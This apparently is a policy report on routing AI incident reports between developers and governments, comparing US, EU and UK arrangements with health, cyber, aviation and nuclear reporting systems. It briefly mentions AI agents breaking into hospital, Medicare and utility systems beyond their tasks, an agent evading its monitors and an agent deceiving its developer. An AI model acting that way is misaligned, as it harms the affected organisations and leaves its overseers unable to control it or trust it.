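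Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software vendor's website, claims that the Force advised agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. CNA describes only options, and those are for infrastructure operators, not AI companies. Emergent also dates the meeting two days later than CNA does, so the claim needs better confirmation.

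The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they exchange information about digital threats, was due to expire in December. If Congress let it lapse, companies would have less protection just as the Force was asking them to share more. In November, the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in *United States* that Congress had also not passed any of the proposed federal duties to report AI incidents.

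Michael promised on 4 November that the Force would publish the laws and regulations that apply to AI developers "in the next week or two", according to Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. A good list would show developers which of the October demands are based on a law, and it would be even more useful if it named the office that receives each report.

### The European Union

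EU law is clearer about who receives reports of serious incidents with general-purpose models. They go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The Commission decides what to do about the model. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

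The AI Act also requires every member state to choose one of its market surveillance authorities as a single point of contact, and the Commission to publish a list of them. Many countries missed the deadline of 2 August 2025. These contact points should help a company find the right regulator in an unfamiliar country, but the Act doesn't give them the job of receiving incident reports and passing them on. A country can have three single points of contact, because its representative on the European AI Board, where member states coordinate, is also one, and the NIS2 cyber security rules require another.

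In the invented Portuguese hospital case, the AI Office would learn from the developer what the model did, while the Portuguese authorities would learn from the hospital what happened to its server and patients. Judging how serious the incident was would require both accounts. Once the relevant part of the Act applies, a national authority that receives a serious incident report about a high-risk system must immediately notify the Commission. The Act has no equally explicit rule requiring the AI Office to pass a report about a general-purpose model to the country where the harm occurred. The Portuguese authorities would depend on the developer deciding that it was appropriate to tell them, or on an official in Brussels contacting them.

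NIS2 handles this better, because when a significant cyber incident concerns more than one member state, the national authorities are supposed to inform the other affected states without undue delay. But the authorities may know little about the AI model involved, and the hospital can't give them information it hasn't received from the developer.

National ministers in the EU are less directly connected to the AI Office than American officials are to CAISSI. The Office's staff report to a European commissioner, while a Portuguese minister would normally hear from her own country's regulator. This makes it harder for one government to pressure the technical staff, but it also means that the minister could first learn of an incident from a newspaper.

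### The United Kingdom

Britain has two capable technical bodies, but no general law requires AI developers to report incidents to either. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It can advise companies but not give them orders. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, takes reports of cyber attacks, helps victims and ranks incidents by severity. In a national emergency, ministers take charge through COBR, the government's crisis committee.

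The two bodies answer to different ministers, the technology secretary for the Institute and the foreign secretary for GCHQ. Suppose a developer tells its usual contacts at the Institute that an agent has got into the computer systems of a hospital in Leeds. The health secretary will hear about it only if those contacts tell the NCSC or the health department. They probably would, since the Institute and the NCSC work together, but that depends on habit and on somebody recognising that a research contact has reported an emergency.

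The British government also has an online service that asks an organisation hit by a cyber attack some questions and then lists the bodies it should contact. The victim still has to write to each of them, and none of them has to check that the others received anything. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would instead have companies in essential sectors send their reports to their regulator and the NCSC at the same time. It was written for the operators of networks and services, so it would cover the hospital's side of the Leeds case better than the developer's.

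| | Who receives | Who decides | Who informs political leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | CISA and law enforcement; CAISSI and NSA if the developer volunteers; the Super Intelligence Force | Each agency under its own laws, with the Force coordinating | The Force, which answers to the president and his chief of staff |
| European Union | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | The Commission for the model; national authorities for the affected organisation | Commission staff tell their commissioner; national regulators tell their ministers |
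| United Kingdom | NCSC for cyber attacks; AI Security Institute by arrangement with developers | Regulators and police; ministers in an emergency | The technology department for the Institute; GCHQ and the Cabinet Office for cyber attacks |

### What the NIST workshop asked for

On 14 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, NIST held a workshop on managing AI incidents. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society took part. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quoted the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for adding AI to existing incident response doctrine.

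According to ExecutiveGov, their recommendations included common formats for incident reports, consistent terms, exercises that simulate agent failures and coordinated ways to share information. Common terms affect whether anyone acts on a report. An Australian executive who heard the Medicare break-in described as "a potential vulnerability", for example, had no reason to put other work aside.

The participants also noticed that information can fail to reach any government office. A model provider, a cloud company and a reseller may each hold some of the records, and an agency that bought the system through the reseller may have no right to question the others. The participants recommended contract clauses on incident notification, audit rights and the preservation of evidence. Governments could use these clauses immediately, because a large customer can demand terms that the law doesn't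 require. The clauses wouldn't help an agency like Services Australia, which was a victim of OpenAI's model but hadn't bought it.

Governments have technical reasons to pass reports on quickly. An AI system may respond differently when investigators repeat the same test, so a specialist who receives the report late may be unable to reproduce the incident. An agent may also have access to several connected services, so cutting off one computer won't necessarily stop it, and the operators of all those services need the warning.

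These are workshop participants' views, and ExecutiveGov's summary gives no measurements of how long reports take to move between offices. Still, some of the ideas have already reached federal guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes the October document as building on the workshop. NIST also plans to update its standard guide to incident response to cover harm from misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions by AI systems. This would give ordinary cyber security teams a procedure for events like the false police tip.

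### Between governments

On 25 September 2026, after Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, together with regular talks on AI. Beijing gave its own account of the talks the next day. Neither government is publicly known to have used the channel to report an incident, and no public procedure defines which events qualify or who must respond.

A channel of this kind is of little use if the other government doesn't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Governments may find it easier to discuss an AI incident that a company caused by accident, but the government receiving the call will wonder whether it really was an accident.

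Allied cyber agencies work together more often. In May 2026, CISA, NSA and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA 2026). The guidance advises organisations that use agents and doesn't create a channel for reporting incidents. But CISA worked on it with the Australian Signals Directorate, so if OpenAI had told CISA about the Medicare portal in August, CISA would have known whom to call in the Australian government.

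Common reporting standards are less advanced than the number of documents about them suggests. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for describing AI incidents in February 2025. It can help governments compare reports, but it doesn't require anyone to send one. American and European definitions also differ. A control incident need not harm anyone, whereas a serious incident under the EU's AI Act generally involves harm, so an American notice about an agent that evaded its monitors might not count as a reportable incident in the EU. Governments could forward such notices without agreeing on a single definition if the sender described what happened as well as how it was classified.

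### A leader's office or a technical one?

Two former government officials told the Associated Press anonymously that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, which it needs.

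No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. CAISSI has stopped publishing its evaluations of AI systems, but Congress was already asking why in August, before the Force existed. Without published evaluations, outsiders can't compare what the centre's staff concluded with what the White House later says, which makes the critics' fear harder to check.

A leader's office can prompt quick action. Clayton says the Force immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies and patch their systems. In Australia, too, a minister's staffer thought to ask about the AI Safety Institute. People close to ministers are used to asking who else needs to know, partly because they expect to be blamed.

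A president's advisers are less suited to judging what a model did. They can follow only a few cases at a time and tend to choose those in the news. An incident involving visa forms on a government website easily gets their attention. An agent that quietly deceives its developer may matter more, but seeing why requires reading a long transcript.

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, told the Associated Press that putting Clayton and Michael in charge frames model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Secrecy would also make it harder to pass reports on, because a county hospital, for example, may have nobody with the clearance to read a classified report.

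Independence doesn't solve the problem of passing reports on either. Britain's institute has far more money than CAISI, but it can't order a company to call a hospital. Senator Edward Markey has proposed a five-member federal board that would investigate major cyber incidents and emerging AI risks but have no regulatory powers. It could give an account of an incident independently of the White House and the developer, though probably long after the affected party needed help.

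The best argument for a direct line to the White House is that someone there can make other departments act. To do that, the White House needs prompt copies of serious notices, but it doesn't need control over CAISI's technical conclusions. Because the reported arrangement is informal, outsiders can't tell whether the centre's staff are sending the White House information or asking for its approval.

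## Have single points of contact worked in other fields?

Long before AI developers had incidents to report, governments had to decide who should receive urgent reports and who may speak about them. In public health, each country has one office that reports outbreaks. In cyber security, national teams pass on warnings about software flaws. American pilots report their mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. During the Three Mile Island accident, one federal official became the main source of news about the reactor, and American emergency managers now often put press officers from several agencies in one room. Researchers have measured the effects of some of these arrangements, but the evidence for others is little more than participants' accounts.

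### Public health: a centre that answers at all hours

In November 2002 people in southern China began falling ill with SARS, a new and often severe pneumonia, but the World Health Organization (WHO) heard little about it until the following February. International rules then required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. WHO's members replaced those rules with the International Health Regulations (2005), which took effect in June 2007 and bind 196 countries. Each country must have a National Focal Point, a centre rather than a person, so that WHO can reach somebody at any hour.

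Suppose a district hospital sees six unexplained cases of paralysis in a week. It tells the regional health office, which tells the ministry. National officials then have 48 hours to assess the event with a decision tool in the Regulations. If it may be an international emergency, the country must notify WHO within another 24 hours, according to *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations*. The Focal Point sends the notice, gathers information from other ministries and passes WHO's messages back to them. Notices can also cover events other than infections. *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011* lists contaminated heparin (a blood thinner) and an oil spill among the events the United States reported.

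WHO's Western Pacific office tests the system almost every year by contacting the region's focal points about an invented emergency. *Exercise Crystal* (Goddard, Khut and Samaan, 2025) analyses 16 of these exercises. On average, WHO reached 99 per cent of participants by email but only 64 per cent by telephone, and in 2016 it reached 8 of 28 by telephone. An email can sit unread, as OpenAI's warning to Services Australia did. On average, 80 per cent of participants notified WHO of the invented event, and 73 per cent contacted another agency or sector in their own country. When the scenario was a radiological event, only 52 per cent did so, perhaps because health officials seldom deal with nuclear regulators. Performance in a real emergency may be worse, since the participants were expecting an exercise.

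A Focal Point may be easy to reach but still need someone else's permission to report. *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* (Packer, Halabi and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of a questionnaire from late 2019. All 196 Focal Points were invited to answer it, and 121 did. Almost all respondents said they had the expertise to discuss an event with WHO. But over 35 per cent said officials in other ministries or agencies had to clear their notifications, and 41 per cent said a lack of authority affected how promptly they notified WHO. Only 55 per cent thought that most or all of their colleagues elsewhere in government knew how and when to contact them. More than half worried about what WHO would do with the information, such as passing it to other countries.

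Most respondents said they usually notified WHO 24 to 48 hours after deciding that an event qualified, and another 28 per cent took 48 to 72 hours. Taken literally, these answers mean hardly any met the 24-hour limit. Only 5 per cent said they had ever decided not to notify WHO of a possible emergency. The survey relies on officials' accounts of their own offices, so it may well understate the problems.

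Reports can also stop before they reach the Focal Point. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) surveyed 56 people trained in outbreak investigation and interviewed 16 of them for *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*. Half of those surveyed said a lack of staff had a high impact on reporting, and the study also identified worries about money and reputation as barriers. Because the respondents volunteered to take part, the survey is better evidence of which barriers exist than of how common they are.

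*Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) used 347 outbreaks publicised by WHO to compare reporting before and after the Regulations took effect in June 2007. Afterwards, an undiscovered outbreak was about 84 per cent more likely to be discovered on any given day, but the time until somebody told the public did not change significantly. Focal points may have contributed little to the faster discovery. Of the dividing years tested, 2005 showed the largest improvement, two years before the Regulations took effect. The spread of online news and the fear left by SARS could explain much of it.

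*Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020) measured the time between a national authority learning of an outbreak and WHO hearing about it, the step that a Focal Point most directly controls. The median rose from one day in 2017 to four days in 2019, while the median time to detect an outbreak fell from 14 days to four. Notification may have slowed because officials who caught outbreaks earlier had weaker evidence and spent longer checking it, much as OpenAI did with the Medicare breach. Missing dates for 64 of the 296 outbreaks may also have distorted the result.

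WHO can act on unofficial news and ask a country to verify it, so it doesn't depend entirely on focal points. At the end of December 2019, it learned of the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan from a statement on the city health commission's website. It asked China for verification on 1 January and received an answer on 3 January, although the Regulations allow only 24 hours. *Timeliness of Nongovernmental versus Governmental Global Outbreak Communications* reports that, on average, unofficial sources made outbreaks public about ten days before governments did, though the difference was not statistically significant.

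Focal points don't always keep the records needed to judge their speed. Australia's National Focal Point handled 951 events from 2014 to 2023. In *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, Talwar and Kirk (2026) couldn't judge its speed because its system did not consistently record when events started or when officials detected them. They also couldn't tell which events Australia had reported to WHO, or why.

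In June 2024 WHO's members agreed that each country must also have a National IHR Authority to coordinate how the country carries out the Regulations. The Focal Point or another office may fill this role. A separate authority could persuade reluctant ministries to cooperate, but it could also add another approval step before a notification is sent.

The comparison with AI works best for authority. A company's contact who needs approval from lawyers and executives is in much the same position as a Focal Point who needs clearance from the trade ministry. It works less well for detection. Doctors and journalists can often see an outbreak that a government would rather hide, but outsiders may never notice that an AI agent has copied a file.

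### Cyber security: one place to call, then one form to fill in

On 2 November 1988 a graduate student released a program, later called the Morris worm, that disabled perhaps a tenth of the 60,000 or so computers on the early internet. Researchers at several universities soon worked out how to stop it but had trouble telling everyone else, partly because many sites had disconnected themselves and couldn't receive email. Within weeks the Pentagon's research agency paid for a coordination centre, now known as CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University so that people would have one place to call. Many countries have since set up national response teams with similar duties.

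In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a response team is most useful when the person who finds a software flaw can't reach the software's owner, or when dozens of products share the flaw. The finder tells the team, which contacts each owner, shares the technical details and agrees a publication date with them. CERT/CC, one such team, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not the owner has a fix.

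Ashish Arora and colleagues tested the effect of this pressure in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010). Using records from CERT/CC and a security website, they found that publication made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed, though CERT/CC may have handled the more important flaws, so some of that difference may not be due to the centre. The study measured how quickly vendors fixed their products, so it is less clear whether a response team would also speed up the notice a developer owes to someone whose server its agent has entered.

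Under the NIS2 directive, companies report significant incidents to their national response team or regulator, and the single point of contact mainly passes notices between countries. A 2016 directive had already required each member state to name such a contact, but this was evidently not enough. When the European Commission proposed replacing that directive in 2020, it complained that member states still shared too little information and lacked a common picture of threats.

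The single entry point that the Commission proposed in November 2025 would help companies that must report one incident under several laws. According to Alston & Bird, the cyber agency ENISA would run a website that accepts reports under the data protection regulation, NIS2, the financial sector's rules and the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital components. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that companies would still report the same incidents under NIS2, with the same information and deadlines, and the portal would forward each report to the right national authorities. A hospital that now reports one stolen file to two authorities could use the portal for both, but would still have to comply with both laws.

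Agence Europe's *trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reports that several governments rejected the idea of a single entry point, citing its complexity and the risks to information systems and national security. The security objection is serious because a database of recent break-ins at Europe's power companies and hospitals would be valuable to an attacker. Six countries, including France and Germany, had circulated a joint paper on the subject, the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications*, in March 2026.

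The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that they want a national entry point in each country and only an information point at EU level. Companies that operate in one country would get most of the benefit of the original plan. A company with an incident in five countries might still need several portals, depending on how lawmakers write the cross-border rules. The single entry point is still a proposal, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* notes that negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position.

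The EU already has a central reporting platform for one law, the Cyber Resilience Act. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to use it to report severe incidents and actively exploited flaws, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours, according to The Legal 500's *EU Legislation Roundup* (2026). The platform is too new to show whether centralizing reports speeds anything up, but it should eventually provide evidence.

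In the United States, the problem is the number of separate rules. *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*, published by the Department of Homeland Security in September 2023, counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more proposed. They differed in what counted as an incident, when the reporting period began and what the report had to contain. The department recommended a model definition, a model timeline and a common form, and suggested that the government look into a single portal.

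Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022. Under the rule CISA proposed in April 2024, companies in sectors such as energy and health care would have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*). CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

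Whether CIRCIA reduces the overlap depends on agreements between agencies. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* explains that a company could skip the report to CISA if it had already reported to another federal agency that shares information with CISA. A power company could write one report instead of the two it now faces if CISA signs many such agreements, but CIRCIA will add another duty to the existing 45 if it signs few. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026)).

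These laws would help less with AI incidents because, unlike AI-specific laws, they mostly require the organisation that was breached to report it. Even with a good reporting form, Services Australia could not have reported a breach it hadn't noticed.

### Aviation: reports to a body that can't punish

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's pilots.

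In 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a programme for reporting near misses. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA understood aviation but had no power over pilots, so in 1976 it began receiving the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude because of a confusing chart can report it to NASA. An analyst, often a retired pilot or controller, reads the report and may call her with questions. NASA then removes her name and sends back the part of the form that identifies her, as proof that she reported. If the chart looks dangerous, NASA alerts the FAA and others who could fix it, but it can't order them to fix it. NASA adds many of the anonymous reports to a public database.

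The FAA may not use these reports to penalise the people who sent them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a pilot's mistake in another way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the mistake within ten days, did not act deliberately and has no recent violations.

NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity, and by the late 2010s it was receiving about 100,000 reports a year. That volume suggests pilots trust the system, but many presumably file to protect their licences. NASA warns that voluntary reports can't show how often something happens. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but so many other things changed that nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the reports.

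Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it passed a law that required aviation staff to report incidents, protected them from punishment for what they reported and made it an offence to reveal the reports. The following year, Danish air traffic control received 980 reports, up from 15 the year before, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003). Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other rose from about 15 to between 40 and 50. Because the law made all three changes at once, the effect of each is unclear. The reports went to the aviation authority itself, which suggests that strong legal protection can sometimes replace a neutral recipient. The protections proposed in Australia for companies that report AI incidents promptly are closer to the Danish approach than to NASA's.

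Anonymity would be harder to provide in AI. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but there are only a few frontier developers, and a careful description of a model's behaviour may reveal which one trained it. NASA's system also isn't meant for emergencies or for warning victims. If OpenAI had sent the Medicare report to a similar body, other developers might have learned from it, but Services Australia would still have needed a separate message naming its portal.

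### Three Mile Island: one official by the reactor

Early on 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania began to lose its cooling water. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, played down the accident. Late that morning the state's lieutenant governor, William Scranton, told reporters that everything was under control. That afternoon he told them the company had given out conflicting information.

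Federal officials added to the confusion. On Friday, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's headquarters near Washington heard of a high radiation reading that a helicopter crew had taken directly above the plant. The staff thought the reading applied to places where people lived and recommended an evacuation. Governor Dick Thornburgh eventually advised only pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but many more people left.

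President Jimmy Carter sent Harold Denton, the commission's head of reactor regulation, to the plant that day, with a direct telephone line to the White House. Although this is the best-known example of a single spokesman, three parties spoke to the public, each on a different subject. Denton became the main source on the condition of the reactor, Thornburgh spoke about evacuation, and the White House spoke about federal help.

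By most accounts, Denton calmed people. He was an engineer with staff inside the plant, he explained things plainly, and he had no part in running the reactor. But the evidence is testimony about one accident, and the reactor was also becoming more stable while he spoke, which may have calmed people too.

Denton couldn't settle disagreements among his colleagues. On Saturday evening the Associated Press quoted an unnamed official at the commission who feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode within days. Denton told reporters that there was no immediate danger. He was right, because the bubble didn't contain enough oxygen to explode, but some of the commission's experts had believed the opposite until Sunday.

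President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. *The Need for Change* (1979) concluded that neither the company nor the regulator had been ready to inform the public, and that officials had often been confused themselves. It recommended dividing the briefing among agencies in advance, rather than appointing a permanent single spokesman. The company would be mainly responsible for explaining the state of the plant, and a state agency for radiation and protection of the public.

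They also found a failure that no spokesman could have prevented. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation much as those at Three Mile Island would 18 months later. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which made both plants' reactors, urged the company to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not done so before the Three Mile Island accident.

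Governments set up a proper contact system for nuclear accidents only after Chernobyl. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the April 1986 explosion for two days, by which time a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. A convention adopted that September requires each country to name a contact point that is available at all times. As with the health regulations, the system depends on governments being willing to use it.

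Denton could stand next to the one reactor that everyone was asking about. An AI company's agents may have reached systems in a dozen countries, and no single expert could answer for all those systems. But the company could still divide the subjects the same way, with its engineers explaining what the agents did and the affected agency telling its users what to do.

### Joint information centres: agree on the facts, then speak separately

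American emergency managers try to keep agencies' public statements consistent without having one agency speak for all of them. In a joint information centre, press officers from the organisations involved work in the same room or on the same call. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *National Incident Management System* (2017) says the participating organisations keep their independence.

After a train carrying chlorine derails, for example, the fire service knows how far the gas has spread, the hospital knows how many people it has admitted, and the railway knows what was in the wagons. Their press officers check these facts against each other, and the incident commander approves a joint statement. The hospital can then answer questions about its patients, and the railway about its wagons, without either guessing how far the gas has spread.

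Evidence that these centres work comes mainly from reviews by people who took part. These participants tend to praise the personal contact and complain about slow approval. A proper test would compare similar disasters with and without a centre, but such cases would be hard to find.

The centres can also make false information sound more certain. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, BP, which owned most of the well, joined the Coast Guard and other agencies in a joint information centre. For about four weeks, the official estimate of the leak was 5,000 barrels of oil a day. Outside scientists soon published much higher figures. The government later put the flow at 53,000 to 62,000 barrels a day, at least ten times the earlier estimate. Staff of the presidential commission that investigated the spill concluded that the low estimates had damaged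 public confidence in the response.

An AI incident would pose a similar problem, since the developer holds the logs and has reasons to prefer a mild account of them. A joint centre could still catch contradictions early, such as the one between OpenAI's email and the more reassuring submission that Australia's minister received. But unless someone other than the developer had seen the logs, an agreed statement would mean only that nobody had objected.

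### Is one voice the right goal?

Contradictory advice does seem to undermine trust. In *Adverse Outcomes Associated With Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (2014), Rebekah Nagler analysed surveys of American adults. Those who had come across more contradictory claims about foods such as wine and coffee were more confused about nutrition. People who were more confused were also more sceptical of nutrition advice in general, including advice that experts don't dispute. The surveys can't prove which caused which, since sceptical people may remember contradictions better.

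Other researchers doubt that centralising communication is the remedy. Caron Chess and Lee Clarke interviewed people involved in the response in New Jersey after letters containing anthrax passed through the state's mail in 2001. In *Facilitation of Risk Communication During the Anthrax Attacks of 2001* (2007), they reported that officials who already knew and trusted colleagues in other agencies communicated better, with one another and with the public. They also warned that tighter central control can suppress the improvisation that a crisis requires. Their evidence comes from interviews in one state, so it is stronger on how informal contacts can help than on how often they do.

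Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, makes a different objection in *"Speak with One Voice" – Why I Disagree*. He argues that if experts disagree and their agencies pretend otherwise, the disagreement will probably leak, and people will wonder what else officials are hiding. He would rather have officials explain who disagrees and why. That seems right for disputes that outsiders will discover anyway, such as the one over the hydrogen bubble. It is less helpful for practical instructions, because people deciding whether to leave their homes need one answer even if the experts were divided.

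An agreed statement can also admit uncertainty. *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people. Giving a range around a number reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while vague verbal hedges reduced it somewhat more. Participants read about subjects such as unemployment, so people in danger may react differently, but the result weakens a common excuse for withholding a partial account, which is that admitting uncertainty will lose the public's trust.

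So agencies and companies have good reason to agree on confirmed facts and instructions to the public, but much less reason to hide disagreement about causes or future risks. An AI company can give the same date for a breach in every statement while its researchers argue openly about why the model carried it out.

### Reachability, speed, consistency, candour and learning

Each arrangement improved something different, and the quality of the evidence varies a lot:

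| Arrangement | What it probably improved | What remains doubtful | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Focal Points | Reachability, at least by email | Speed of notification; authority to report | Exercises, surveys and before-and-after comparisons |
| Disclosure through response teams | Speed of software repairs | Notice to owners after a break-in | Statistical comparison without random assignment |
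| Single entry points for cyber reports | Perhaps paperwork | Everything else | Mostly plans; one new EU platform |
| Protected aviation reports | Candour and learning | Effect on accidents | Counts of reports, and a before-and-after comparison in Denmark |
| Denton at Three Mile Island | Consistency | Agreement among experts | Testimony about one accident |
| Joint information centres | Consistency | Accuracy | Mostly participants' own reviews |

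Reachability is the easiest of the five to test, because an outsider can call the number at night and see whether anyone answers. Candour is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the reports that people chose not to write. Researchers have to infer it from changes such as the one in Denmark. A single measure of speed would have hidden the delay in the African figures, where detection got faster but notification got slower.

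The evidence for legal protection and a clear right to report is somewhat better than the evidence for merging channels. Reports in Denmark multiplied after staff gained protection. Many focal points, by contrast, had a telephone, a mandate and the necessary expertise but still had to wait for another ministry's approval. However, none of these studies randomly assigned countries or companies to different arrangements, and none involved an organisation whose own product had caused the damage without being instructed to.

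## Which arrangement between companies and governments would work best?

A single contact at an AI company will probably achieve little if they have to wait for someone else's approval, as many of the health focal points do. The company gains more from someone whose job is to make sure that everyone who needs to know about an incident is told.

The simplest arrangement leaves each department to talk to its own counterpart, as OpenAI's security team did when it wrote to Services Australia's inbox for security tips. The company and the government could instead each send every message through one office. They could also keep several channels open and have one person on each side keep a record of who has told whom what and take responsibility for any gaps. Many companies and agencies could also share a neutral clearing house, which would forward each notice to whoever needs it.

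For most companies and governments, the best arrangement seems to be several channels with one accountable owner. A clearing house would be a useful addition, mainly for warning other developers and reaching countries that a company seldom deals with. Nobody has compared the four designs at AI developers, so this conclusion rests on argument and on experience in other fields. Whether the company has a deadline for its first notice matters more than which design it uses, because staff can decide to delay a notice under any of them.

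### One Saturday under four designs

In a hypothetical case, an engineer discovers on a Saturday that her company's AI agent has broken into a water utility's billing server and changed some customers' records.

If each department has its own channel, she can phone the utility's technicians within the hour and answer their questions herself. But she has no contact at the data protection authority, and the lawyer who does may not hear about the break-in until Tuesday. Nobody is responsible for telling the country's AI safety institute about it.

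If the company and the government each communicate through a single office, the engineer briefs her company's office, which briefs the government's. The government's office then looks for the utility. Everyone receives the same text. When the utility's technicians ask which records the agent changed, their question goes back through both offices, whose staff can't read the logs.

With a shared record, the engineer phones the utility, then opens a case. The record's owner sees that nobody has told the data protection authority, asks the lawyer to do it by noon on Sunday, and checks that she has. Both women work from the same list of confirmed facts.

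A clearing house would take one report from the company and forward it to the utility, the authority and the national cyber response team. Its staff might also notice that another developer had reported the same faulty test tool a week earlier. But they would have no first-hand knowledge of the incident, so the utility would still want to talk to the engineer.

| Design | Speed | Consistency | Candour | Resilience | Accountability |
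|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each department has its own channel | Fast where a counterpart exists | Poor | High between specialists | A failed channel affects one recipient | Weak; nobody answers for gaps |
| One office on each side | Depends on staffing | Best | Lower, because intermediaries edit | Poor | Clear on paper |
| Several channels, one owner of the record | Fast if staff needn't wait for the owner | Good if staff use the record | Fairly high | Good | Clear |
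| Neutral clearing house | Slower first call, faster warning to others | Good | High if it can't punish | Poor without a backup | Blurred; the sender can say it told the clearing house |

These ratings are judgements, and each depends on how people run the arrangement. For example, a shared record doesn't help if staff fill it in a week late.

The government also needs one agency responsible for each case, or it may overlook some of its own offices, as Australia's government at first overlooked its AI Safety Institute. A technical agency with staff on duty at night could take this role, keep a list of whom to tell, and copy in ministers automatically. In Washington, several agencies may claim the role, so they would have to agree on which one is responsible for each case.

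### What a hub saves and what it risks

The usual argument for a hub is that it needs fewer links. Five departments and eight outside bodies make 5 × 8 = 40 possible pairs. Connecting them through one hub takes 5 + 8 = 13 links, or 14 if each side has its own office and the two offices talk to each other. The difference grows as more parties are added. Six developers and one contact in each of 30 countries make 180 pairs, but a hub would need only 36 links.

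The figure of 40 exaggerates the burden, because most of those pairs never need to talk. A press officer, for example, has no reason to contact a cyber response team. The ten pairs among the company's own five departments matter more for inconsistency, because it is by talking to each other that colleagues discover they have promised different things. With a shared record, five people can read one page instead of holding those ten conversations.

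Sending messages through a single hub also has a drawback, which invented figures can illustrate. Suppose the hub misses one message in ten. Adding a second, independent route with the same failure rate would cut the misses from ten per hundred incidents to one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). But both messages would arrive in 81 of those hundred cases, and if the accounts differed in a fifth of the 81, recipients would have about 16 contradictions to sort out.

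It is usually better to risk sending conflicting accounts than to risk sending none, because a technician who receives two conflicting accounts at least knows that something happened and can ask about it. This benefit is smaller if recipients can't tell that both accounts concern the same event.

Real routes are rarely independent, though. If the engineer never tells a colleague what she saw in the log, every route fails. If half of the hub's misses happen for reasons like this, five messages in a hundred are lost whatever the company does, and the second route reduces the misses only from ten to a little over five. Sending messages through two offices in a row is worse than using one, because if each office independently drops one message in ten, 19 in a hundred are lost instead of ten.

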